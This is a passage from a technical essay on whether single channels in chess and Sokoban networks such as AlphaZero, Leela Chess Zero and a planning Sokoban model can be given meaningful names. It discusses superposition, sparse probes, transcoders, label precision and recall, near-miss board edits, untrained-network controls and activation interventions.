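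Adding inputs for empty squares solves that problem, and inputs such as "bishop or queen on d5" would shorten other rules. But someone has to think of these inputs beforehand. If a unit responds to a concept that isn't among them, the tree will either fit badly or approximate the concept with a clumsy combination of other inputs.

Random games also make the task easier, because they produce many combinations of discs that sensible players would avoid, and this helps a tree separate one condition from another. In grandmaster games, pieces occur together so regularly that several rules may fit equally well, and a tree may pick a piece that usually appears alongside the relevant one. Rules can be hard to tell apart even in random games. Zhang describes a feature with the rule "all four corners are occupied and three edges are full", but in the example game it is active only at the last move,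 so "the game is almost over" might fit just as well.

The architectures differ too. OthelloGPT's neurons sit between two sets of weights inside a layer, and each applies its own nonlinear function. AlphaZero's published maps describe the running total at the end of each layer. The grids between the two convolutions inside a block would be a closer counterpart to OthelloGPT's neurons, but the team published no maps for them.

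Layer 1 would be the best place to start, because a tree's rule can be checked against the filters there. The tree would need only 117 inputs, 13 for each of the window's nine squares (the twelve types of piece and "empty"), plus inputs for the earlier positions and the board-wide planes if necessary.

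## Whether a single channel is the right thing to name

Even if tests with combinations of pieces proved that the unit at e4 in channel 10 responds only to two pawns facing each other, the name would describe just that unit. Applying it to the whole channel assumes that the other 63 units do the same and that the network keeps this information in one channel instead of spreading it over many.

### From one square to the whole channel

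The first assumption can be checked in layer 1 without the network. The shared weights refer to squares relative to the unit's own, so channel 6's pattern of a pawn, a bishop and a knight shifts with the unit. It is on d3, e3 and f3 for the unit at e4, and on d4, e4 and f4 for the unit at e5. That arrangement is rare, so the two units' covariance maps would probably look quite different, even though the filter is the same.

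Some of the published names cannot be right for every unit in a channel. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes channel 8 in layer 1 as detecting an opponent's light-squared bishop. No input plane gives the colour of the squares, so the filter can only respond to a bishop at certain distances from the unit's own square. For the unit at e4, the light squares in the window are e4 itself and its four diagonal neighbours. The same five positions are dark squares for the unit at e5, so the weights that make the unit at e4 respond to light-squared bishops make the unit at e5 respond to dark-squared ones. Of the 36 units that compute the same function, 18 are on dark squares, so the name is wrong for half of them. The word "central" in the description of channel 10 has the same problem, because the same filter at b3 would respond to opposing pawns on the wing.

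Names for layer-1 channels should therefore be relative, such as "an opponent's bishop diagonally next to this square". In deeper layers, even a relative name may be wrong at other squares, because the edge of the board affects most units there. A name that fits a channel in one layer may also not fit it in the next, as channel 8's changing map suggests. Probes for whole concepts show a similar change across layers. In well-trained networks, their accuracy for threats and for the difference in piece counts peaks in an early layer and then drops sharply. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network either discards this information after using it or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Every label should therefore include the layer and the squares where it applies.

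### Why AlphaZero's channels are special directions

At one square, a layer's 256 activations define a point in a 256-dimensional space. Each channel is one axis of this space, but a pattern could correspond to any other direction, such as 0.6 times channel 3 plus 0.8 times channel 7. Naming channels makes sense only if something about the network makes patterns tend to align with the axes.

In some networks, there is no reason to prefer individual channels over mixtures of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a small network that compresses its input x to Wx and then reconstructs it using the same weights. Replacing W with OW, where O is any rotation, can change every compressed number but does not change the output, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a related result for idealised networks in which each layer adds to a running total and nothing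 else acts on that total. For any invertible matrix R, there is an equivalent network whose running total is Rx instead of x. If R has no zeros, each coordinate of the new running total mixes all the coordinates of the old one.

This equivalence fails for AlphaZero, because a ReLU acts on every channel separately after each block. Suppose two channels hold 3 and 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 2.83 and −1.41, and the ReLU turns −1.41 into 0. Rotating back gives 2 and 2, so the original values are lost. In general, the only change of axes that is safe for all activations is to renumber the channels. (Without the cap of 15, one could also rescale them.)

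The skip connection also favors keeping information in the same channel, because to move a value to another channel, a block has to subtract it from the first and add it to the second.

These arguments make it likely that the axes matter, but not that each has a simple meaning. They also depend on how often the ReLU changes its input. Where the sums stay between 0 and 15, the skip connection carries a mixture of patterns forward just as well as a single pattern.

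*Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether the channels of a convolutional network are easier to interpret than other directions in the same layer. It took 256 channels from the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and counted the visual concepts that matched individual channels. It then rotated the axes at random and counted again. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's output stays the same. If every direction were equally easy to interpret, the rotation would not change the count. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that the count fell significantly, both in a network trained to recognise places and in one trained to recognise objects.

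*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) also found that image networks trained from different random starts tend to develop similar, though not identical, axes. The early layers may be an exception. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), random rotations did less damage to the first few layers of a vision network than to later ones. This would be a problem for AlphaZero, because the maps that are easiest to name are in layer 1. The same paper suggests freezing the early blocks as a simple way to give separately trained networks the same axes. Researchers could then check whether a channel's name still fits after a new training run.

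### Three patterns in two channels

Even with a ReLU, a network can store more patterns than it has channels, which is called superposition. Suppose three patterns, A, B and C, are so rare that two of them almost never occur together. The network can represent A with channel 1 alone, B with channel 2 alone, and C with both. Later filters can recover each pattern with a weighted sum and a ReLU.

| On the board | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | A: ReLU(c₁ − c₂) | B: ReLU(c₂ − c₁) | C: ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1) |
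|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, A and B occur together, and the network misidentifies them as C. If this happens rarely enough, representing the extra pattern may help the network more than the errors hurt it.

Covariance maps would mislead a reader here. Channel 1's map would mix the pieces of A and C, which may be unrelated, and no channel would have a map of C alone. An ablation would also be confusing, because setting channel 1 to zero removes A but also makes later layers process C as B.

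Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found signs of this in a convolutional image classifier whose neurons researchers had already studied in detail. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split this neuron mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton penalised activity more strongly, the third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger, which suggests the third was an artifact of the method. Other autoencoder features responded to curve orientations that no single neuron covered.

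Someone naming this network's neurons one by one, however carefully, would have missed those orientations. Gorton presents the results as examples from a very early report, so they don't show how common such cases are.

### What the sparse probes show

AlphaZero's probes provide some evidence that its units specialise. For each probe, McGrath and colleagues chose the weights w, one per activation, and a constant b to minimise

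average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄| + |b|),

where z is the layer's activations in a position, c is the concept's value there, and λ controls the size of the penalty. Penalising absolute values sets most weights to exactly zero. (For yes/no concepts, the probe passes w·z + b through a function that turns it into a probability.)

They used up to 100,000 positions for training and another 30,000 for testing. From layer 10 on, a probe of this kind explained more than 75% of the variance in the overall evaluation by Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine. They find it striking that a small fraction of a layer's units is enough for accurate predictions, and conclude that channels learn to specialise in distinct functions.

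The probe results do not fully support this conclusion. One per cent of a layer is still 164 units. The penalty also pushes the probe to use few units even when many contain the same information. If two units always have the same activation, the probe can use either and ignore the other. If one unit's activation is always twice the other's, the probe will use the first, because that unit needs only half the weight. The units it uses may also be involved in other concepts. The probes therefore show that a few units are enough to predict a concept, but not that these units are dedicated to it or that the rest of the layer lacks the information.

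Sparse probes can also underrate a channel. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that is active on the square of an opponent's queen whenever that queen can be captured. The channel would represent this concept perfectly, but a sparse probe might keep only the weights for squares where queens are often captured and miss the other cases. Penalizing all 64 weights of a channel as a group would solve this and would also test directly whether a few channels are enough.

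The penalty lowers accuracy most for concepts spread over many units. The paper suggests this is one reason probes for threats are relatively inaccurate. The concepts with low accuracy are disproportionately about pawns, perhaps because the board has more pawns than any other type of piece. The name proposed for channel 10 is also about pawns, so the success of probes for other concepts gives it little support.

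### Factorising a whole layer

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought of. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for patterns without being told what they are. For one position, McGrath and colleagues arrange a layer's activations in a table Z with 64 rows, one per square, and 256 columns, one per channel. They approximate it as

Z ≈ ΩF,

where F contains 36 factors, each a list of 256 numbers, and Ω contains 36 weights for each square. They find F and Ω by minimising the squared error over 10,000 positions, with no negative entries allowed. For each position, 64 × 36 = 2,304 weights then replace 16,384 activations. The factors themselves stay the same for all squares and positions.

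A factor is a direction in the space of channels, and its weights can be drawn as shading on the board. The paper describes one factor in layer 3 as a count of the opponent's pieces that can move to each square, which would be useful for working out exchanges. This name covers the whole board, whereas a name read from one unit at e4 has to be extended to the other squares.

The 36 factors in each of 20 layers make 720 in total. The paper names only a few and states that most factors in later layers remain unexplained. It suggests possible reasons: 36 may be the wrong number of factors, activations may no longer line up with their squares, or the factors may represent something too complex to understand without the earlier layers. Switching from channels to directions therefore doesn't guarantee that names can be found.

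The method also has trouble with superposition. In the example with three patterns, C is the sum of A and B, so the factors (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce all activations exactly, and C would never get a factor of its own. And because the method uses fewer factors than channels, it can't list more patterns than there are channels.

### Sparse features in Leela Chess Zero

Sparse features reverse this design. There are many more of them than dimensions, but only a few can be active at once. In the example, C would get its own feature, because describing it then takes one active feature instead of two. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* applies this idea to BT4, a Leela Chess Zero network with 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square.

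Each layer of BT4 has an attention module, which moves information between squares, and an MLP, which processes each square separately. The study trains a sparse replacement for each. For the MLP, this is a transcoder, which receives the same input x as the MLP and learns to reproduce its output in two steps:

z = the 30 largest entries of W_E x + b_E, with all others set to zero

output ≈ W_D z + b_D.

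Here z has 16,384 entries, one per feature, and fewer than 0.2% of them are active on any given square. Each column of W_D is the direction that one feature adds to the output.

The replacement for attention also has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active per square. Each feature gathers a single number from other squares. A feature's activation on h7, for example, is a sum with one term per square, so researchers can see that most of it came from a bishop on d3.

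Both replacements are approximations. They explain more than 60% of the variance in every module's output, so in the worst cases up to 40% could be unexplained. Names for the features describe only the part of the output that the replacements reproduce.

The three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored the features and MLP neurons without knowing which were which. They gave these scores out of 5.

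| Type | Consistency of activations | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The attention features may deserve a higher score, because the players did not see which squares the activations came from. The gap between features and neurons is large, and the features also had higher complexity scores, which suggests that triviality does not explain their greater consistency. But the comparison has no control with randomly rotated axes, so although it shows that some directions are better than the neurons, it does not show that the neurons are no better than arbitrary directions.

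### Precision and recall of a label

The study checks names against hand-written rules and reports precision and recall for each name. A feature counts as active on a square when it exceeds 10% of its maximum. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active.

| Rule for the active square | Layer (from 0) | Precision | Recall |
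|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight is there | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A pawn of the player to move can capture a piece there | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The network's preferred move ends there | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| The player's queen or rook can give check there | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The network's preferred move starts there | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| It has the same colour as the square of the player's king | 7 | 100% | 8.6% |

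The first name works in both directions, because the feature is active when there is a knight and only then. The name for the feature about the preferred move's starting square works in only one direction. Of the 1,000 such squares in 1,000 positions, the feature would be active on about 17, and it would also be active on two other squares. The name is usually right when the feature is active, but it is far too broad, because someone who knows the preferred move still can't predict whether the feature will be active. The study attributes low recall to feature splitting, in which several features each cover part of what a person would call one concept. If the other features were equally narrow and didn't overlap, it would take about 59 of them to cover all the starting squares.

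High precision also means little without knowing what share of squares satisfy the rule. Only one square in 64 is the start of the preferred move, so 88% precision is far above chance. But half of all squares are the same colour as the king's square, so a feature active on random squares would reach 50%. An example in the study shows the king-colour feature active on all squares of that colour. If it always behaves this way, a recall of 8.6% means it is active in about one position in twelve. The name then describes which squares the feature is active on, but not what those positions have in common, which may be more important.

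Low precision with higher recall indicates the opposite problem, where the feature is often active even though the rule doesn't hold. The study attributes some of this to weak activations on irrelevant squares, which count as full errors under a yes/no rule. A rule can also test for less than the name implies. The study calls the feature in the fourth row a "checkmate target", but its rule tests only whether the queen or rook can give check, so even perfect scores would support only a name that refers to check.

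The table shows only a selection of interpretable features, so it doesn't show what share of features can be named. *Chessformer* (2026) comes closer to an unbiased sample. It trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on Maia-3, a transformer that predicts human moves, and annotated the first 20 features of each transcoder layer. The features are in arbitrary order, so taking the first 20 doesn't favor interpretable ones. The paper describes the features as highly interpretable. Some were hard to understand from the positions that activated them most, but looking at which squares were active made them clear.

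A sparse feature can also be too small a unit to name. In one position, one of BT4's candidate moves is a checkmate on h7 that depends on a bishop on d3. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that bring information about the bishop to h7. The directions they add are similar, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random features. Removing any one of them had only a weak effect on the move, but pushing against all three at twice their normal strength reduced its probability from 28.75% to 0.7%. "Bishop control" is therefore a better name for the group than for any one feature.

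### From transformer neurons to AlphaZero's channels

The low ratings for BT4's neurons suggest that AlphaZero's channels may also be hard to name, though the two kinds of unit differ. BT4's neurons, like OthelloGPT's, are intermediate results inside a layer, whereas the units on AlphaZero's maps have to carry everything that later layers need. In a transformer, nothing like AlphaZero's ReLU singles out the axes of the running total. Each MLP neuron does have its own nonlinear function, which makes its axis special too, but the players still found these neurons inconsistent, so a special axis is not enough to make a unit easy to name.

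Even in transformers, the axes are not completely arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each unit in one language model to the unit in another that correlated with it most, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the original axes. De Varda and colleagues also cite work by Khosla and colleagues that found special axes in vision and hearing networks, but they point out that two networks can share an axis without it matching any concept people have a word for.

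The best evidence for naming channels comes from a convolutional network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and labelled 75. A typical label is "a box on this square will be pushed to the right". They then changed activations to make the network choose a different move, using either the labelled channels or directions found by probes.

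| What they changed | Success with channels | Success with probe directions |
|---|---|---|
| Planned movement of boxes | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Planned movement of the player | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The same kinds of channel appear in four other networks trained from different random starts. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the original network, also trained sparse autoencoders on it. Every interpretable feature the study found already existed as a single channel. For features about the next move, the channels' F1 scores were on average 5.9 percentage points higher than those of the autoencoder features. Probes that could combine all channels did about as well as single channels.

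Looking for directions other than single channels gained almost nothing in this network, but channels and concepts did not match one to one. Twenty channels represent box movement in only four directions, and 29 combine two or more directions of movement.

Sokoban is also a much simpler game. A network that has to represent only a few dozen patterns can give each its own channel and gains little from superposition. AlphaZero has 256 channels per layer but probably has to represent many more patterns than that, since it has to track twelve types of piece, their possible moves, threats and pawn structures. Its channels are therefore likely to be harder to name than the Sokoban network's, especially in the middle and later layers.

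Researchers could use an open convolutional Leela network of AlphaZero's size to test how much harder single channels are to interpret than other directions. They could train sparse autoencoders on the 256 activations at each square, then ask chess players to rate how interpretable single channels, randomly rotated channels and sparse features are, without telling them which is which. If single channels scored no better than rotated ones, naming them would have little value. If they scored as well as sparse features, naming them would be justified, and much simpler than naming sparse features. Researchers should test each layer separately, because the answer for layer 1 may not hold for layer 15.

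## Testing whether a channel's name is true and whether the network uses it

Even if single channels are the right thing to name, a name such as "opposing central pawns" for channel 10 still has to be tested. The table lists four claims the name could stand for, from weakest to strongest, with the test each one needs. In this simplified example, the label means that the player to move has a pawn on e4 and the opponent has one on e5, and the unit is the one at e4 in layer 1.

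| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The activation covaries with the two pawns | Compute the covariances over a sample of positions |
| The two pawns predict the activation in new positions | Score the label on games that nobody used to choose it |
| Adding or removing a pawn changes the activation | Edit positions and run the network again |
| Changing the activation changes play | Overwrite the activation and compare the network's outputs |

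The published maps provide evidence only for the covariance. A name can pass one of these tests and fail the next. For example, a companion piece may predict the activation in new games, but moving that piece may not change the activation. An activation that follows the pawns perfectly also makes no difference to play if later layers don't use it.

### Predicting the activation in new positions

Suppose 100 of 1,000 new positions contain both pawns, and the unit is active in 120 positions, including 90 of those 100. Both pawns are present in 75% of the positions where the unit is active, and the unit is active in 90% of the positions with both pawns. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two percentages, is 0.82.

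Both percentages are necessary, as they were for the sparse features in Leela Chess Zero. Labels are often checked only against the positions that activate a unit most, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only how often the label fits when the unit is active. If "opposing central pawns" fits those positions, the broader label "a pawn in the centre" does too. Mixing the most active examples with an equal number of random ones doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers made labels too broad by adding wrong cases, the correlation on such a mixture fell for only about 60% of units.

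Some scores also give a label too much credit for the many positions where the unit is inactive and the label doesn't apply. If a unit is active in exactly 1% of positions, and a label covers all of these and as many others, the label is wrong half the time it applies but agrees with the unit in 99% of positions. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random active position above a random inactive one (with ties counting half), is 0.995. Its F1 score is 0.67, which reflects the label's errors much better. Like correlation, F1 passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests.

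A label that does well on one score can still do badly on another. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) give labels of language-model features four scores. "Clarity" measures whether new texts written to fit the label activate the feature more than random texts do. "Responsiveness" measures whether existing texts that fit the label activate it more than those that don't. "Purity" measures whether strong activations occur only for the labelled concept, and "faithfulness" measures whether changing the feature makes the model write about that concept. From one set of published labels, they picked the 10% that did best on a popular score, which measures how well a language model can predict activations from the label. These labels were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

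Testing on new positions also can't rule out that the unit responds to something else that usually accompanies the pattern, a point McGrath and colleagues make about their probes. A high score on held-out positions shows that a relationship generalizes, but a relationship caused by a confounder can generalize too. For example, pawns on e4 and e5 are typical of openings that begin 1.e4 e5, in which White's knight often goes to f3, a square inside the unit's window. A unit that responds to this knight might predict the pawns better than chance in every new collection of grandmaster games.

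### Near misses

Most positions without the two pawns are easy cases because they look nothing like the pattern. A harder test uses positions that differ from the pattern in only one respect. Press and Golubev built such a test in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), but for language models' explanations of chess engines' moves rather than for channel names. They state that it doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning.

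One method starts from a position with a best move and a weaker alternative, and has Stockfish play on from both. A language model is given four positions that follow the best move and four that follow the alternative, and writes a rule that should be true of the first group and false of the second. One such rule, "Black has a pawn on d6", separated the examples but does little to explain why one side is better.

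To expose rules like this, Press and Golubev add "nearby negatives". They follow a good continuation for some moves, then have the player with the advantage make a weaker move that loses it. The board still looks similar, and Black still has a pawn on d6, so the rule is true when it should be false. A rule's score is the lowest of its accuracies on new positives, ordinary negatives and nearby negatives. Eight language models given only the examples and a prompt averaged between 3.1% and 17.3%. One model's rule was that White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5. It fitted the examples but was true of every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

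The same scoring would work for channels. Suppose a unit is active whenever my pawn is on e4, whether or not the opponent's pawn is present. As before, both pawns are present in 10% of positions and only mine in 20%.

| Positions | Share in which "opposing pawns" gives the right prediction |
|---|---|
| Both pawns present | 100% |
| All positions without both pawns | 78% |
| Only my pawn present | 0% |

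Over all positions, the wrong name is right 80% of the time. Taking the lowest of the three figures gives it zero.

Other near misses test other parts of the name. In each row below, the rest of the position stays the same.

| Near miss | Better name if the activation stays high |
|---|---|
| The opponent's pawn is on e6 instead of e5 | "My pawn on e4" |
| My pawn is on e2 instead of e4 | "Opponent's pawn on e5" |
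| The opponent has a knight on e5 and the pawn on e7 | "My pawn on e4 cannot advance" |
| The opponent's pawn is on d5 instead of e5 | "Central pawns in contact" |

If the activation stays high in several rows, the simplest name that covers them is probably the right one. For example, a unit active in the first, third and fourth rows probably just detects my pawn. Testing the word "central" requires a separate comparison with pawns on d4 and d5. The input also shows the pawns on e4 and e5 on those squares when Black is to move.

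Grandmaster games contain many of these near misses, but the positions also differ in other ways. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) avoided this when studying an AlphaZero-style network for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. For each pattern, the study compared boards that contained it with boards where the pattern's pieces had been moved to random places, so the number of pieces could not be used to tell which boards had the pattern. In chess, random placement often produces absurd positions, so it is better to move a pawn along its own file.

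### Editing the board

Editing a position and running the network again shows whether the pawns themselves change the activation. Suppose we move the opponent's pawn from e5 to e6, in the earlier positions as well as the current one. In layer 1, e6 is outside the unit's window, so the unit can only respond to the pawn's disappearance from e5. If the activation stays the same across many such positions, the pawn only tended to appear alongside whatever the unit responds to.

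Editing both pawns gives four versions of each position: both on their squares, only mine, only the opponent's, and neither. Write a for the unit's activation in each version. The following number then shows how the unit combines the pawns:

interaction = a(both) − a(only mine) − a(only the opponent's) + a(neither).

A unit that is 1 when both pawns are present and 0 otherwise has an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A unit that is 1 when at least one pawn is present and 0 otherwise has an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A unit that adds 0.5 for each pawn has an interaction of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. These three units can have identical covariance maps, but their interactions differ. Companion pieces can't affect the result because the rest of the board is the same in all four versions.

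In deeper layers, a unit can respond to the side effects of an edit. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* illustrates this with a queen that stands between its own king and an opposing rook. Moving the queen out of the rook's line stops the rook from capturing it but also puts the king in check, so either fact could explain a change in activation. In some positions, another piece can block the line instead. This protects the queen without exposing the king, but it also ends the pin and moves the blocking piece from its previous square.

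Every edit to the board changes more than one concept, so a convincing test needs several edits with different side effects. Removing the pawn on e5 changes the material balance. Moving it to e6 keeps the balance, but the pawn then attacks d5 and f5 instead of d4 and f4, and my pawn can advance. Swapping it with a knight elsewhere keeps both the balance and the obstacle in front of my pawn. If the activation falls by a similar amount each time, the best explanation is that the opposing pawn is no longer on e5. As a control, the test also needs edits of the same size that leave both pawns in place, such as removing a pawn on the a-file.

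### An untrained network as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. This was a statistical error, because they had tested a great many regions and deliberately had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for interpreting neural networks can fail in a similar way, because they also produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests is often not enough, because an effect can be far above chance and still be no larger than in a random network. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a random network for comparison.

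In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, had a language model describe the features, and tested how well each description identified the words on which its feature was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. But only the trained networks' features became less tied to single words in later layers.

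Chess may be less prone to this problem. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. They suggest this is because useful chess concepts aren't necessarily rare, whereas many words are rare and meaningful on their own, so even a random network preserves useful structure already in the text.

Covariance maps of AlphaZero's first layer are likely to look meaningful even without training. Like a trained filter, a random 3×3 filter at e4 depends on only nine squares, so its covariances would also cluster around e4. If all its weights have the same size and a random sign, and the pieces occur independently, a piece with a positive weight has a covariance proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability that the piece is on that square.

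| Piece with a positive weight | Share of positions | p(1−p) | Relative opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| My pawn on e4 | 30% | 0.21 | 100% |
| Opponent's pawn on e5 | 20% | 0.16 | 76% |
| A bishop on some square in the window | 2% | 0.02 | 9% |

A quarter of such filters, or about 64 of 256, would have positive weights for both pawns. Many of their maps would also show other pawns, but some would probably look like channel 10's. A map that shows two opposing pawns is therefore weak evidence that training produced a detector for them.

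The two cases are easier to tell apart by testing how well the label predicts the activation. If an untrained unit is active in half of all positions, including the 10% that contain both pawns, then only 20% of its active positions contain them, and its F1 score is 0.33. A higher activation threshold might raise this score, so the same threshold search has to be run on both the trained and untrained networks.

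The comparison must also account for how people found channel 10, because someone who looks through 256 channels for a nice pattern will tend to find one. The fair procedure is to create 20 untrained networks, find the best F1 score for "opposing central pawns" among each one's 256 channels, and compare these 20 scores with channel 10's. If the trained network had no advantage, the chance of its score beating all 20 would be at most 1/21, or 4.8%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the same formula, 1/(B+1), for the smallest p-value that a test with B random networks can produce.

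The AlphaZero team used related controls for its probes. It trained probes on the raw input and on random numbers in place of a concept, and followed each probe through training. It used no such control for the maps, although its paper mentions earlier work in which explanations of a trained and an untrained model looked the same.

### Changing the activation

To test whether the network uses a channel, researchers should first predict what changing its activation will do. If later layers use channel 10 to detect that the pawn on e4 is blocked, lowering the channel's activation should raise the network's raw score for the illegal move e4–e5. When e5 is empty and the move is legal, raising the activation should lower that score. The scores for captures by the pawn should change much less.

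Setting the activation to zero is the simplest intervention, but McGrath and colleagues warn that changing internal values may take the network far outside the conditions it was trained on and make later layers behave incoherently. Activation patching is safer. The experimenter moves the opponent's pawn to e6, records the channel's activation, and substitutes that value when the network processes the original position. The network receives a value that the channel takes in an almost identical position, but the combination of activations may still be unusual because other channels continue to register the pawn on e5.

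The result also needs a comparison with other interventions of the same size. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests a feature's label by amplifying that feature in a language model, then amplifying a different one, and checking whether the label fits the first set of texts better than the second. For channel 10, the comparison could be changing other channels at e4, or changing channel 10 at squares without pawns. The OthelloGPT ablations made a similar comparison by silencing neurons in positions with and without their pattern.

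Puri and colleagues measure the effect of changing a feature with

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀).

R₀ is the share of outputs that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share produced by any of several changes. Negative scores are set to zero. With R₀ = 20% and R_max = 60%, the score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Because the formula uses the best of several attempts, random variation alone can produce a positive score, which is another reason to compare the score with an unrelated feature's. A chess version could use the share of positions in which the network gives e4–e5 a higher raw score than any other pawn move.

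The name may still be right if the intervention has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that networks often have several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so removing one changes nothing. AlphaZero could have separate channels for each pawn's position and use them to compute that the path is blocked. Changing several candidate channels together would test for this. An effect that appears only when they all change should be attributed to the group rather than to any single channel.

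Good play is not enough to show that a channel matters. Lovering and colleagues tested their Hex network on nine patterns that Hex players learn, some of them useful for winning and the others showing which moves are useless. For each useful pattern, they built 100 boards on which the network would win if it made the right moves and lose otherwise. By the end of training, the network could use all of these patterns to win, and probes could detect them in its activations. But they note that they did not test whether failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board leads to a mistake there. Their results therefore show that the network represents the patterns and can play them, but not that it plays them because of those representations.

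Their study also found that the full program, with its search, passed the tests earlier in training than the network alone. Search can make up for something the network has not learned, and it might also make up for an altered activation. So if altering a channel changes the network's policy, the network uses that channel, but one would also have to run the search to find out whether AlphaZero would play a different move.

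### Channel labels in a Sokoban network

Taufeeque and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of channel labels in a game-playing network, using one that plays Sokoban. This network keeps the contents of its channels from one move to the next, so it can store a plan. They sorted its 96 channels into groups. The table lists the groups and, where reported, how often changing a group's activations changed the network's move as intended.

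| What the channels represent | Number of channels | Success of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Future movement of boxes in one direction | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future movement of the player in one direction | 10 | 53.2% |
| Movement in several directions | 29 | – |
| The next move, marked on the player's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| The next move, marked on every square | 4 | 99.7% |
| Targets, boxes or the player | 8 | – |
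| No label | 21 | – |

The first three groups contain 59 "path channels" that together hold the network's plan. Some predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict later moves. Having both helps when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions at different times. The evidence for these predictions is AUC, which can stay high even when a label is too broad. This matters here because a box rarely moves in a given direction from any particular square.

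A second test is less affected by this problem. Taufeeque and colleagues used linear regression to predict each channel's activation from five features of the current board, such as the positions of boxes and empty targets, and twelve features of future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 66.4% for box-movement channels, 50.8% for player-movement channels and 48.0% for channels that represent movement in several directions. Unlabelled channels reached 40.2%, so the test separates them only weakly from the several-direction channels. They consider these figures lower bounds because yes/no features can't capture gradual changes in a plan.

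When the regression used only the five features of the current board, the correlation was below 20%. The paper reports this for all channels, which is hard to reconcile with the 76.7% for target channels in the full regression, since targets are among the five features. A covariance map of current pieces would therefore miss most of what the path channels represent. At best, the maps for channels that represent "a box here will move left" and "a box here will move right" might both show a box on that square. Some AlphaZero channels with confusing maps could also have simple labels about future moves. To find those labels, one would have to compare activations with the moves that the network prefers or that follow in the game.

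The regression also showed that many channels store information one or two squares away from the square it concerns. Taufeeque and colleagues found these offsets by shifting the features up to two squares in each direction and keeping the best fit. The same method could test whether AlphaZero's units at e4 represent something about e4.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network needs the path channels by erasing what those channels had stored from earlier moves, while letting the network recompute the channels from the current board.

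| Channels erased | Drop in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Erasing 37 path channels does about four times as much damage as erasing the 37 other channels, so the path channels store information that the network needs later. This doesn't show that all 59 path channels are labeled correctly, since some could be labeled with the wrong direction or have no useful role.

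Interventions test the labels more directly, because if a label is true, changing its channel on the right square should produce the predicted move. Taufeeque and colleagues tried this on 10,000 moves. They attribute the low success rate for player movement to the test including moves where the player was pushing a box, when these channels don't matter. Probe directions were less successful, they think, because the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, the confounding that McGrath and colleagues warn about.

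The labels also helped explain and fix a failure. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, says that an interpretation should predict when a model will fail and which interventions would change this. The Sokoban network, trained on 10×10 boards, fails on zigzag levels larger than 15×15. On large boards, the activations in the path channels fade as the plan gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25×25.

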